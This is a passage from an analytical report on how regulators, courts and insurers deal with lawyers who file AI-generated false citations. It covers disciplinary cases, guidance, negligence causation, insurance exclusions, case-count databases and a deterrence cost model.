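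The tribunal accepted that "mistakes happen" and that many do not call for discipline. But Kumar misused AI again a day after the SRA had explained the problem, and this counted most against him. The tribunal struck him off and wrote that it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI misuse alone.

The second half of that statement is surprisingly harsh. Kumar had no client to harm, and all four authorities were real cases, although he cited some under the wrong number and misdescribed others. The tribunal's own judgment gives two different numbers for one of them, *SRA v James*, which supports its view that a wrong number alone is not misconduct. The tribunal also gave little explanation of why careless use of AI showed a lack of integrity, which Kumar had denied, and not just incompetence. Because the conviction was enough to end his career, the tribunal did not need to decide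 what sanction the AI misuse deserved by itself, and it left later panels free to judge other facts differently.

The tribunal heard the AI charge less than two months after the SRA brought it, and four and a half months after Kumar filed his defence. By contrast, the SRA took almost two years to start tribunal proceedings over the conviction. The AI charge moved quickly because the SRA was the opponent in the case and read the false citations itself, so it didn't have to wait for a judge to refer them.

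#### Comparing the outcomes

Crabill lied to a judge about a client's case and was back at work after 90 days, while Kumar admitted using AI as soon as the SRA asked and lost his registration. The different legal systems and Kumar's conviction explain some of the difference. Arleesha Wilson's indefinite suspension in Ohio is also hard to compare, because it covered more than her invented cases. There are still too few decisions to say how a false citation alone will affect a lawyer's career.

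Professional discipline reaches people whom a court might treat as members of the public. Layla Parsons, who had qualified as a barrister but was not practising, cited four invented cases in a family dispute while acting first as a lay advocate and then for herself. She reported herself to the Bar Standards Board (Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*).

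### Which guidance binds

Regulators have published a lot of guidance on AI, but a lawyer can normally lose their licence only for breaking the conduct rules the guidance is based on.

| Place | What binds lawyers | What advises them |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, solicitors | SRA Principles and Codes of Conduct | SRA warning notice, August 2026 |
| England and Wales, barristers | Core Duties and rules in the BSB Handbook | BSB guidance, May 2026; Bar Council note, November 2025 |
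| Canada | Each province's conduct rules, and court rules | Law society papers, such as Ontario's of April 2024 |
| Australia | Each state's conduct rules, and court practice notes | Joint statement by bodies in three states, December 2024 |

The SRA's warning notice comes closest to being a rule, because the SRA takes it into account when enforcing its codes, and solicitors who fail to "have proper regard" to it risk discipline. Under the notice, solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and supports the argument. Supervisors stay accountable for work done through others. The SRA does not prescribe a method of checking.

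The verbs in the Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) help to separate duties from advice. Barristers "must" be open about their AI use if a client or court asks, and must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. They "should" understand how a tool was trained. The BSB only "encourages" them to match their precautions to the risk. It rates drafting court submissions as high risk and checking spelling as low risk.

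The guidance also treats AI as outsourcing, and under an existing rule barristers remain responsible for work they outsource. They should keep proper records, which may include logs of their prompts. Such a log could help an investigator establish what the tool produced, but not whether the barrister had opened the cited cases.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers, has a separate note on AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the note reflects what the profession expects but is not formal BSB guidance. Ignoring it would not automatically be misconduct, but a tribunal might use it to judge what a competent barrister would have known.

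Canada has no national regulator for lawyers. The provincial law societies' papers mostly explain how existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, apply to AI. Courts set the binding rules specific to AI, such as the Federal Court's declaration requirement, and breaking one can also be evidence of misconduct.

Australia's joint statement, from regulators and professional bodies in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia, is more cautious than the English guidance. It advises lawyers to limit AI to low-risk tasks that are easy to verify, such as suggesting a structure for an argument. The statement is only advice, unlike the New South Wales Supreme Court's ban on AI-written affidavits, which lawyers must obey.

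### How many referrals lead to discipline

No one appears to have counted how many court referrals over AI end in public discipline. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, but it did not track what happened to the lawyers afterwards. The SRA has not said how many of its 42 reports have led to a penalty.

The BSB's general figures are only a rough guide to what happens to court referrals over AI. In 2024/25 it assessed 1,883 reports of all kinds and concluded 92 investigations, about one for every twenty reports, according to Law Gazette. It closed 53 cases after a disciplinary tribunal, about 3% of the reports. Court referrals over AI should lead to investigation and discipline much more often, because they come with a judge's findings and the false document, while a fifth of the BSB's reports came from people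 representing themselves in court.

Disciplinary outcomes would be difficult to count properly because private warnings don't appear in public records, many referrals are too recent to have finished, and some lawyers hold licences in several states. Public decisions are therefore a poor sample, probably weighted towards repeat offenders and lawyers with other misconduct. The SRA could provide part of the count by publishing the outcomes of its 42 reports.

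### Slow punishment or quick training

UIC Law Library describes courts sending "a bar referral forwarded to whichever authority is still paying attention". The implied complaint that some authorities neglect these referrals has some force. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, then fined him and referred him to the state bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). If the bar takes a year to act, his clients during that year have only his word that he now checks his citations. Delay also weakens the warning to other lawyers, since those who read about a referral rarely hear the outcome.

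The case for education is that many of these lawyers made one careless mistake with a tool they did not understand, and the court has already punished them. Taking away a lawyer's licence also leaves clients without their lawyer, and many false citations come from immigration and housing cases, where a client may struggle to find another one. Dino reports that the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, welcomed the SRA's warning notice and asked for continued clear guidance as AI develops.

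Education is a better response to an honest first error, but regulators shouldn't assume that the error is the first. A lawyer who files one unchecked brief has often filed others, and the opposing side may have missed the fake citations. An investigator could check the citations in the lawyer's last ten filings in a day or two. If they are accurate, training and a period of supervision make sense. If they aren't, or if the lawyer lied when a judge asked about the error, as Crabill did, the case for suspension is much stronger.

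Speed matters in either case, and regulators can act both quickly and fairly by requiring a second lawyer to check a lawyer's court filings while they investigate. This protects clients at once, and regulators can easily lift the requirement if the complaint fails. However, a lawyer who practises alone would have to find a colleague willing to do the checking, and probably pay them.

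## When the client sues: negligence and insurance

A regulator can stop a lawyer from practising, but that does not repay a client for what the lawyer's mistake cost. To recover the money, the client usually has to sue and prove that the lawyer owed a duty of care, that the lawyer's work was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss of a specific amount. When a lawyer has cited an invented case in a court filing, duty and carelessness are usually easy to prove, but causation is much harder.

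### Duty and carelessness

A lawyer owes a duty of care to clients, and someone can become a client without paying or signing anything. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a Minnesota case, a woman met a lawyer once about her husband's paralysis after hospital treatment. The lawyer had done no real research but told her he did not think they had a case, and the deadline for suing passed. The couple won about $650,000 from the lawyer's firm. Rowson's *AI and law firm risk* lists chatbots that answer queries among law firms' uses of AI. If a firm's chatbot wrongly told a visitor that they had no claim, the visitor could similarly argue that they had become a client, though the firm would point to any disclaimer on its website.

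The standard of care requires lawyers to do the research, though it does not require them to be right. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), a California divorce lawyer assumed without checking that his client had no claim to her husband's military pension. The state's Supreme Court held that lawyers must know basic legal principles and find other rules that standard research would readily turn up. Opening a case before citing it is a basic part of standard research.

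It is now harder for a lawyer to argue that nobody expects research software to invent a case. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) calls such falsehoods a foreseeable engineering risk and notes that ethics guidance since 2024 has told lawyers to learn the tools' limits. As for lawyers who avoid AI, Niya Phiri, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Law Gazette that there will be a "tipping point" after which AI becomes part of judging whether a solicitor performed reasonably.

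Breaking a conduct rule does not automatically make a lawyer liable to a client. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a breach gives the client no separate right to sue but can be evidence of carelessness. A sanction order can also help the client, but it concerns the lawyer's duty to the court, and the lawyer may be able to contest its findings in the client's case. England has a stricter rule on earlier findings. Under *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), an earlier civil judge's findings are generally not evidence in a new case, so a client might have to prove again that the solicitor checked nothing, though the false document and the solicitor's own admissions would usually be enough to prove it.

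American clients suing for negligence normally need another lawyer to testify about what competent lawyers do. Courts make an exception for mistakes that any juror can recognise, such as missing a filing deadline. Citing a case that nobody looked up probably qualifies too. A client would normally still need an expert if the lawyer had checked only a sample of an AI tool's summaries of 5,000 emails. English judges usually decide for themselves what a competent solicitor would have done.

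### Proving that a careful lawyer would have won

American courts often test causation through a "case within a case". The client presents the original dispute again, as a competent lawyer would have argued it, and must show that they would have won. If they would have lost anyway, the lawyer's carelessness did not cause the loss.

This is a particular problem with invented cases, because a tool may invent a case when no real one supports the argument. In *Russell v. Mells*, a Florida appeal described in Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers’ Professional Liability* (2026), a lawyer cited one non-existent case and two real ones with quotations that came from elsewhere. She said that real law supported her argument. Her side lost, and the court referred her to the state bar. If her client sued, that statement could be the client's best evidence, because it implies that a careful brief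 would have cited real authority. She could reply that the judges already knew Florida law and would have ruled the same way whatever she cited.

A claim can also fail because the lawyer's error came after the client's loss. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Lawyers for Chicago Housing Authority used ChatGPT to cite nonexistent court case*, the housing authority's lawyers cited an invented Illinois Supreme Court decision when they asked a judge to reconsider a $24 million verdict over alleged lead poisoning. The jury had already reached that verdict, so the invented case could not have caused it. At most, the authority lost a chance of getting the verdict changed.

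#### A claim with a 30% chance

Suppose a lawyer's careless use of AI ruins a claim worth 400,000 that had a 30% chance of success. In most US states the client usually recovers nothing for the lost claim, because they must prove that they would more likely than not have won.

English courts can award the value of the lost chance, an approach dating from *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958). Here that would be 30% of 400,000, or 120,000, possibly minus the legal costs the client would have paid. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Perry v Raleys* (2019) that the client must first prove that they would probably have brought the claim, and done so honestly. The chance must also be real and substantial.

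| Chance of winning 400,000 | Damages in most US states | Damages in England |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 120,000 |
| 60% | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| 90% | 400,000 | 360,000 |

The two approaches give lawyers different incentives. If lawyers ruined ten of the 30% claims, about three would otherwise have succeeded, so the clients lost about 1.2 million. English damages would total the same amount, while American damages would be zero. With ten 60% claims, the clients lost about 2.4 million, but American damages could reach 4 million. English damages are closer to the clients' losses if judges can estimate the chances well. The American approach avoids putting a doubtful percentage on every lost case, but it gives lawyers little financial reason to take care over weak claims. An American client may sometimes recover the value of a lost settlement instead if they prove that the other side would have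 made an acceptable offer.

Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that a patient suing a hospital failed to get a new trial, and that the patient's lawyer must pay damages and expenses for relying on precedent that AI had made up. To recover the value of the claim from the lawyer, the patient would have to prove that a proper appeal would have won a new trial and that the patient would have won that trial. If each had a 60% chance, an English court could multiply the two and award 36% of the claim's value. In Michigan, a judge would decide how the appeal should have gone, as a question of law, and a jury could then decide the claim against the hospital. If the patient won both, they could recover in full.

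### Losses that are easier to prove

Some losses do not depend on whether the client would have won the case. A client who paid $8,000 for a brief that the court threw out can ask for that money back. If a court orders the client to pay the other side's costs of answering the brief, the loss is the amount in the order. Some American courts also make lawyers give up fees even when the client proves no loss, as the Texas Supreme Court allowed in *Burrow v. Arce* (1999). But that remedy is for serious disloyalty, such as lying to a client, and carelessness alone would not normally justify it.

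When a court ends a case because of false citations, the client can easily prove that the lawyer's conduct caused the dismissal. Fortune (2026) describes an Alabama family who lost a trust dispute this way when the state's Supreme Court dismissed their appeal. If they sued their lawyer, they would not need to speculate about whether better citations would have persuaded the judges to hear the appeal. But they would still have to prove what the appeal was worth, since a dismissal does not turn an appeal with a 30% chance of success into a winning one.

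In England, individuals and small businesses can take a complaint about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation or a refund of fees without a trial. This suits small losses much better than a negligence claim. The SRA's insurance rules require a firm's insurer to cover compensation that the ombudsman awards, but not fee refunds, which the firm may have to pay itself.

### Convicted clients

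People convicted of crimes face more obstacles when they sue their lawyers. Many US states require them to get the conviction overturned first, and some also require proof that they were innocent. The Kentucky Supreme Court adopted the first requirement in 2019, in a case brought by a man who had pleaded guilty to a tax offence. English courts usually refuse to hear a negligence claim that amounts to an attack on a conviction that still stands.

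These rules stop one court from treating a person as guilty while another awards them damages for the conviction. But they can also prevent a client from suing a careless defence lawyer. John Farris, whose lawyer filed the invented quotations from CoCounsel, was disputing only his sentence. If the errors had gone unnoticed and he had lost, a rule that requires a client to overturn the conviction could have blocked his suit. The errors were noticed, however, and the Sixth Circuit gave him a new lawyer and new briefs before deciding the appeal, which helped him much more than a right to sue would have.

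A defendant can also ask a court to undo a conviction or sentence because of the lawyer's poor work. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the defendant must show that the work was unreasonably bad and that there is a "reasonable probability" the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. That probability can be below 50%, but citing an invented case for an argument that was bound to fail would not meet the test. In Hannah Payne's case, the false citations came from the prosecutor rather than her own lawyer. American prosecutors are generally immune from damages for what they file in court.

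### Work that no judge or opponent checks

An opposing party has a reason to check citations, so a false one is more likely to go unnoticed in an uncontested case. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), a junior associate at the large firm Pinsent Masons was involved in sending England's High Court a letter with a false citation. The case was an uncontested application to transfer a group of insolvency appointments. According to Law Gazette, the judge found a failure to supervise and said that a court is "particularly exposed" to being misled when there is no opposing party. The firm reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay the extra costs.

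That case at least came before a judge, but perhaps nobody outside the firm will read a letter of advice critically, and the other side of a contract may benefit from a mistake in it. Suppose a company is buying a competitor, and its lawyers use an AI tool to summarise 1,000 of the competitor's contracts. The tool overlooks a clause that lets the biggest customer leave if the business changes hands. Checking every statement in the summary against its source would not reveal the omission, and the buyer might learn of it only when the customer left.

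The buyer would also have to prove what it would have done with the right advice. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the leading English decision on this, solicitors had not warned a buyer that a deal left it exposed to liabilities under old leases. The buyer had to prove that it would probably have asked for better protection. It then needed to show only a real and substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. In California, *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) requires the client to prove that careful work would probably have produced a better deal, or that the client would have been better off with no deal.

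Most of the largest malpractice claims seem to come from work outside litigation. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 13 insurers by the insurance broker EPIC. The insurers reported 15 claims of at least $100 million, and only one appears to have involved litigation. 77% of the insurers listed trusts and estates among the three practice areas that produced the most claims. These figures cover all malpractice claims, not just those involving AI, but they suggest that the most expensive AI errors may also happen outside court.

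A mistake in a will can stay hidden until the client dies, and the loss then falls on the people who should have inherited. In *White v Jones* (1995), the House of Lords allowed two daughters to sue a solicitor who had delayed preparing their father's new will so long that he died before it was ready. Many US states also let intended heirs sue, but some limit such claims to the lawyer's client.

A client who discovers a lawyer's mistake late may still be able to sue. In England, the client normally has to bring a negligence claim within six years of the damage, or within three years of when they could reasonably have discovered it, with an outer limit of 15 years from the careless act. California normally allows one year from discovery and no more than four from the mistake, but time does not run until the client has suffered actual injury. Lawyers may therefore face claims in the 2030s over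 documents they drafted with AI tools in 2024, and could have difficulty proving what they checked.

### Few lawsuits in public view

By May 2026, the AI insurance firm Testudo had tracked 720 US incidents in which a lawyer was sanctioned or disciplined over AI hallucinations, according to Insurance Insider. No named client suit or settlement over such an error appears to be public. Arleesha Wilson's former clients in Ohio won a malpractice judgment, but Court News Ohio attributes it to a dispute over a roofing contract, not to her invented cases.

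There is better evidence of claims that have stayed private. Seven of the 13 insurers in the survey had seen more AI-related claims over the past year, according to EPIC. The survey's author, Eileen Garczynski, told Insurance Business that insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen claims. The change is real, but its size is unclear because an insurer that went from one claim to two would count as having seen an increase. "AI-related" claims could also include leaks of client data. The 13 insure more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning US law firms, so the survey is weaker evidence about lawyers who work alone.

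In England, John Wooldridge of the broker Howden told Law Gazette that there had been no significant AI-related claims. Frank Maher, a lawyer at Keystone Law, had seen limited exposure, mainly to costs orders over AI hallucinations.

Public suits are few partly because many losses are too small to be worth suing over. A client seeking to recover $8,000 in fees could easily spend more than that on a lawyer and an expert. When the loss is large, the insurer has good reason to settle early and ask for confidentiality, so the dispute may never reach a public court. Some clients have agreed to private arbitration in their engagement letters. Others do not know about the error, or have a lawyer with neither insurance nor money. Most US states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. The small number of public suits is therefore weak evidence of how much AI errors have harmed clients.

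### What the insurance covers

Malpractice insurance usually works on a claims-made basis, so a claim falls under the policy in force when the client makes it. A firm that accepts an AI exclusion when it renews in 2027 could therefore lose cover for work it did in 2025. Policies normally let firms preserve their cover by reporting a known problem to the current insurer before renewal. A lawyer who finds an invented case in old work should report it promptly, and should read the policy before writing to the client, because many policies forbid admitting liability without the insurer's consent. The lawyer can still tell the client what happened.

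Most American policies have no express AI exclusion, according to the broker Sean Burke in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, but some insurers have started to add them. Insurance Insider reports that Hamilton has used broad exclusions since 2024 and that Berkley has drafted one for any incident that arises from actual or alleged AI use. Read literally, Berkley's wording could remove cover for a contract error because someone used AI to draft an unrelated clause. Most legal professionals now use these tools, so such an exclusion could affect a large share of a firm's work.

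Other gaps in cover are easier to miss. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing AI cover across the wider market through definitions and application questions. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points to an older gap in policies, which commonly exclude losses where the firm has limited its right to recover money from someone else. Most AI vendors' terms cap what the vendor will pay, so a firm could reduce its cover by accepting them, unless the insurer changes the policy's wording.

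Lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions. If a court fines a lawyer for a false citation, the insurer may therefore refuse to pay the fine but still cover the client's claim over the same mistake. An order to pay the other side's legal fees is harder to classify because it both punishes the lawyer and compensates the opponent. Insurers also generally exclude dishonesty, so a lawyer who lies about using AI may lose cover that an honest but careless lawyer would keep, though innocent colleagues often stay covered.

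#### Compulsory cover in England

The SRA requires English solicitors' firms to carry insurance of at least £2 million per claim, or £3 million for most incorporated firms, with defence costs on top. The insurer cannot cancel or refuse cover because the firm broke a policy condition or lied in its application, so clients remain protected. It may use only the exclusions listed in the SRA's rules, so it could not add a blanket AI exclusion to the compulsory cover unless the SRA changed those rules. Maher expects insurers to ask for AI exclusions eventually, as they did with cyber risks.

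If a firm closes without a successor, its last insurer must normally cover claims for six more years. The SRA runs a separate fund for some later claims, which could matter to a family if the closed firm made a mistake in a relative's will.

The limit per claim could become a problem if an AI tool repeats a mistake. A policy may treat similar mistakes in "a series of related matters or transactions" as one claim. Suppose a firm uses a tool to draft 200 leases in one development, and the same faulty clause costs each tenant £50,000. The total loss is £10 million, but if the leases count as related, the compulsory cover could stop at £3 million. If the 200 tenants were unconnected clients in different towns, each would probably have a separate claim with its own limit. The UK Supreme Court held in *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017) that the transactions have to be connected in some way, so using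 the same faulty template would probably not be enough to make them one claim.

### Whether insurers can demand better checking

Courts usually see a lawyer's methods only after something has gone wrong, but an insurer can ask about them at each policy renewal, compare many firms, and charge careless ones more. Insurers have reason to do this, since 11 of the 13 in EPIC's survey reported materially higher defence costs and most planned to raise their rates in 2026. Burke expects firms without documented AI protocols to lose access to the best terms within 12 to 18 months.

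One firm owner told Law Gazette that the insurance renewal form contained a surprising number of questions about AI, including what staff were doing with the tools. In a poll at a Law Society conference, reported in the same article, almost half of the delegates thought individual fee-earners were responsible for managing AI use, and only 24% named the supervising or managing partner. Requiring a partner to answer for AI use on the renewal form could at least correct that view.

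So far, though, the questions are shallow. Burke calls the American ones "largely a check-the-box inquiry". Marc Rowson, of the broker Lockton, says that English insurers mainly want to know whether a firm has a risk policy and don't ask in detail what it contains. A firm could truthfully say that it has one even if its lawyers ignore it, as Kathryn Williams ignored her firm's policy in *Withers*. Burke also recommends getting clients to sign off on AI use, calling this "a great protection against a future claim". But a client who agrees to the use of AI has not agreed to unchecked work.

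Competition makes it harder for insurers to demand proof that firms check AI output, because they could lose business to insurers that ask only for a short written statement. Law Gazette reports that the cost of English firms' primary cover fell by an average of 11% as a share of fee income in 2025/26, and that most insurers were willing to accept short declarations instead of long application forms. In April 2026, 44% of firms chose policies longer than 12 months, up from 9% in 2023, so insurers will also question them less often. In England, an insurer that did demand proof still could not refuse a client's claim on the ground that the firm had ignored its own checking policy.

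Insurers have limited reason to care about false citations in court, since they generally don't pay the fines and the firm may have to pay the first part of any claim itself. They have more reason to care about deals and wills, where one error can cost millions. They could ask firms for evidence that lawyers check this work, such as a sample of AI-reviewed contracts that a second lawyer had read in full. At present they appear to ask mostly for descriptions of firms' policies.

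Insurance could lead to less checking of AI output. Goodman, in *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance to protect themselves*, reports that Crosby, an AI-based firm that reviews commercial contracts, wants liability insurance for its AI agents so that they can work autonomously. Its lawyers currently review every output, but its chief executive, Ryan Daniels, expects this to become unnecessary. Goodman points out that unsupervised output would not meet the professional requirements for legal advice. An insurer willing to cover it would have to measure how often the agents make mistakes, a more demanding test than today's renewal forms. But a client who relied on a bad contract would still have to notice the error, prove the loss and make a claim.

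## Whether penalties have reduced the errors

If the threat of penalties makes lawyers check their work, an AI-assisted filing should be less likely to contain an invented case now than when Castel decided *Mata* in June 2023. Nobody has measured this likelihood directly. Most arguments about deterrence rely instead on a count of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

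### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he was teaching about the limits of language models and found little data on hallucinations, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

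Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the AI use. Some entries record only a warning or a show-cause order, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

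Charlotin's database leaves out errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them, and all errors in contracts and private advice. Totals also differ by source, even for published decisions. In June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

Charlotin also markets an automated citation checker that grew out of the database, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem. But he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

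The worldwide total was 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. It reached 1,352 in April 2026, 1,455 on 17 May and 2,334 by 23 November. When Demir consulted the database, it had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Most entries involve people without lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a breakdown from April 2026: 803 of 1,345 incidents involved people representing themselves, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these shares are not error rates.

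It makes sense to count lawyers separately when judging whether penalties deter them. Langham (2026) and the legal data company Vaquill (2026) have both done this for the United States using Charlotin's data. Langham did so for Maryland's bar association on 27 July, in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, and Vaquill did so on 12 October.

| Year | All US cases (Langham) | US cases involving lawyers (Vaquill) |
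|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

### Why a rising count does not show that penalties fail

If cases continue at the pace of the first nine months, 2026 will end with about 465 involving American lawyers, 2.2 times as many as in 2025. But lawyers were also using AI more. According to the 2026 Legal Industry Report, the share of legal professionals using it for work grew 2.2-fold in a year, to 69%. Among summer associates, the law students who work at firms during their holidays, the share rose from 80% to 96%, according to a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

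So lawyers' cases have grown about as much as they would have if each AI user had kept making known errors at the same rate. The comparison is rough because the survey includes people who never go to court and counts users rather than filings. If each user also drafted more with AI, the error rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen.

Wider use can't explain the jump from 14 cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Some of it probably comes from how the database was compiled, since Charlotin had to find the older decisions after the fact. Opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, and judges now write about a problem they might once have handled briefly at a hearing.

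Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to produce more filings, so the number of errors could rise even if the error rate fell. If filings doubled and the error rate fell by a third, there would still be a third more errors. They nevertheless treat the growing number of known cases as a challenge to the prediction that sanctions would make people careful. The growth shows that penalties have not stopped the errors, but it doesn't show how many there would have been without them.

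### Why a falling count is also hard to read

The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Part of the drop is probably due to delays in recording decisions. About 940 of the decisions now in the database date from before 2026, but it listed only 712 at the end of 2025. There was a similar delay in the spring. Based on the latest figures, and assuming an even flow during the second quarter, courts had issued about 1,630 of these decisions by 17 May, when the database listed 1,455. Charlotin added the other 175 or so later. If there is a backlog of that size today and it all belongs to the fourth quarter, that quarter's count would rise from 117 to about 290, a faster pace than in the first quarter. The decline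 between the first and third quarters is harder to attribute to recording delays.

That figure also covers everyone worldwide, and the American data on lawyers do not clearly follow it. Langham counted 256 lawyers' cases from 2026 by 27 July, or about 1.2 a day. Vaquill's figure for 10 October was 361. The increase of 105 works out to about 1.4 a day, though some of those additions were older decisions.

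The type of error may be changing as well. If lawyers replaced ten invented cases with ten misdescribed real ones, judges would catch fewer of them, and the count of detected errors would fall even though the filings were no more accurate.

### The rate that nobody has

Judging whether penalties have reduced the errors requires knowing what share of lawyers' AI-assisted filings contain a hallucination, including hallucinations that nobody noticed. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of filings, establish which ones involved AI, and check every citation in those.

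The nearest published estimate comes from Clio, a company that sells legal AI. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 known American cases of hallucination by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, which gives one known case per 41,000 lawsuits. Clio acknowledges that this leaves out undetected errors and includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI. If, for example, people had used AI in one lawsuit in ten, and courts had caught one in twenty of the lawsuits with hallucinations, the rate among lawsuits involving AI would be 200 times higher, or about one in 200.

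Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that the figure excludes debt collection and that the researchers believe they are the first to try to estimate AI use in state trial court filings.

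One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their detectors using filings with known hallucinations from Charlotin's database and filings from before ChatGPT. Even so, their estimate of a third of complaints can't simply be combined with Clio's. Complaints usually cite few cases, so the estimate is weak evidence about briefs, where most invented cases appear.

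### Which lawyers appear in the data

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, examined who gets caught. She downloaded Charlotin's American cases on 9 October 2025 and kept the 114 in which a lawyer or paralegal had filed errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. The orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She then looked up the firms and the parties they represented.

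The 114 cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Half (65) were lawyers practising alone, and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The remaining cases, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category.

Courts named the AI tool in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Claude in five, Copilot in four, and Gemini and Lexis's tools in three each, with some cases involving several tools. A year later, Vaquill found that 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model.

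These shares describe who got caught, so they can't be used to rank firms or tools by carelessness. Small practices dominate the profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. ChatGPT would also appear in most of the cases if it is the tool most lawyers use. Large firms may also find and fix more of their errors before a judge writes about them. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, and left out expert witnesses and the 160 cases involving people without lawyers.

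Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days. These repeats may not show that penalties fail, because the lawyer with four cases could have filed all four documents before any court responded to the first.

### When checking is worth the money

Economists often treat deterrence as a comparison of costs. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and checking them properly takes four hours. At $300 an hour, the check costs $1,200. A lawyer who cared only about money would do it if the chance of a penalty, *p*, multiplied by its size, *F*, came to more than the cost of checking, *c*:

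*p* × *F* > *c*, so *p* > *c* ÷ *F*

A $5,000 penalty therefore justifies checking only if a lawyer who skips it has at least a 24% chance of being penalised. For a penalty of $110,000, about the total in *Couvrette*, a 1.1% chance is enough.

A lawyer's chance of being ordered to pay is the product of three probabilities: that the brief contains an invented case, that someone notices it, and that the court then orders a payment. At the fabrication rates that Liu and colleagues measured, an unchecked brief with 40 AI-generated citations has at most a 39% or 93% chance of containing an invented case, depending on the model. Of the 587 entries in Vaquill's count, 158 (27%) record a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000.

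Even if every fake led to a written decision, the chance of having to pay would be about 11% at the lower rate (0.39 × 0.27) and 25% at the higher one. A $5,000 penalty would justify four hours of checking only if that chance were at least 24%, which the higher rate barely reaches. At the median penalty of $3,000, the chance would have to be 40%. So for most lawyers, the money they might have to pay a court or an opponent is not a good enough reason to check.

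Very large penalties are too rare to change the result. Langham found only six American cases with penalties above $50,000 in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. Even if all six involved lawyers, that is 1.3% of the 464 lawyers' cases in that period. By the same calculation, a $50,000 penalty would need a 2.4% chance of being imposed to deter carelessness, and the actual chance is below 1.3% because most careless lawyers never appear in the database.

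Fines may be better at getting lawyers to do a quick check than a thorough one. Looking up 40 cases at two minutes each costs $400 at a rate of $300 an hour, which is worth spending to avoid a $5,000 fine if the chance of being fined is at least 8%. A lawyer who reasoned this way would confirm that each case existed but not check the quotations, so false ones would remain.

#### Reputation, discipline and overconfidence

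Fines are only part of what a lawyer can lose. The amounts for lost business and lost work below are assumptions.

| Expected loss if caught and penalised | Total | Chance needed to justify a $1,200 check |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment | $3,000 | 40% |
| Larger fine | $5,000 | 24% |
| Larger fine, plus $20,000 in lost business | $25,000 | 4.8% |
| The same, plus a one-in-five chance of a suspension costing $45,000 | $34,000 | 3.5% |
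| *Couvrette* total | $110,000 | 1.1% |

Reputation makes the biggest difference, partly because a published opinion can embarrass a lawyer even if the judge imposes no fine. If exposure would lose the lawyer $20,000 in business, a 6% chance of it would justify the full check. With a 39% chance that the brief contains a fake, courts would need to expose only about one in six briefs with fakes to reach that level. The risk is smaller for a lawyer whose clients never read court opinions.

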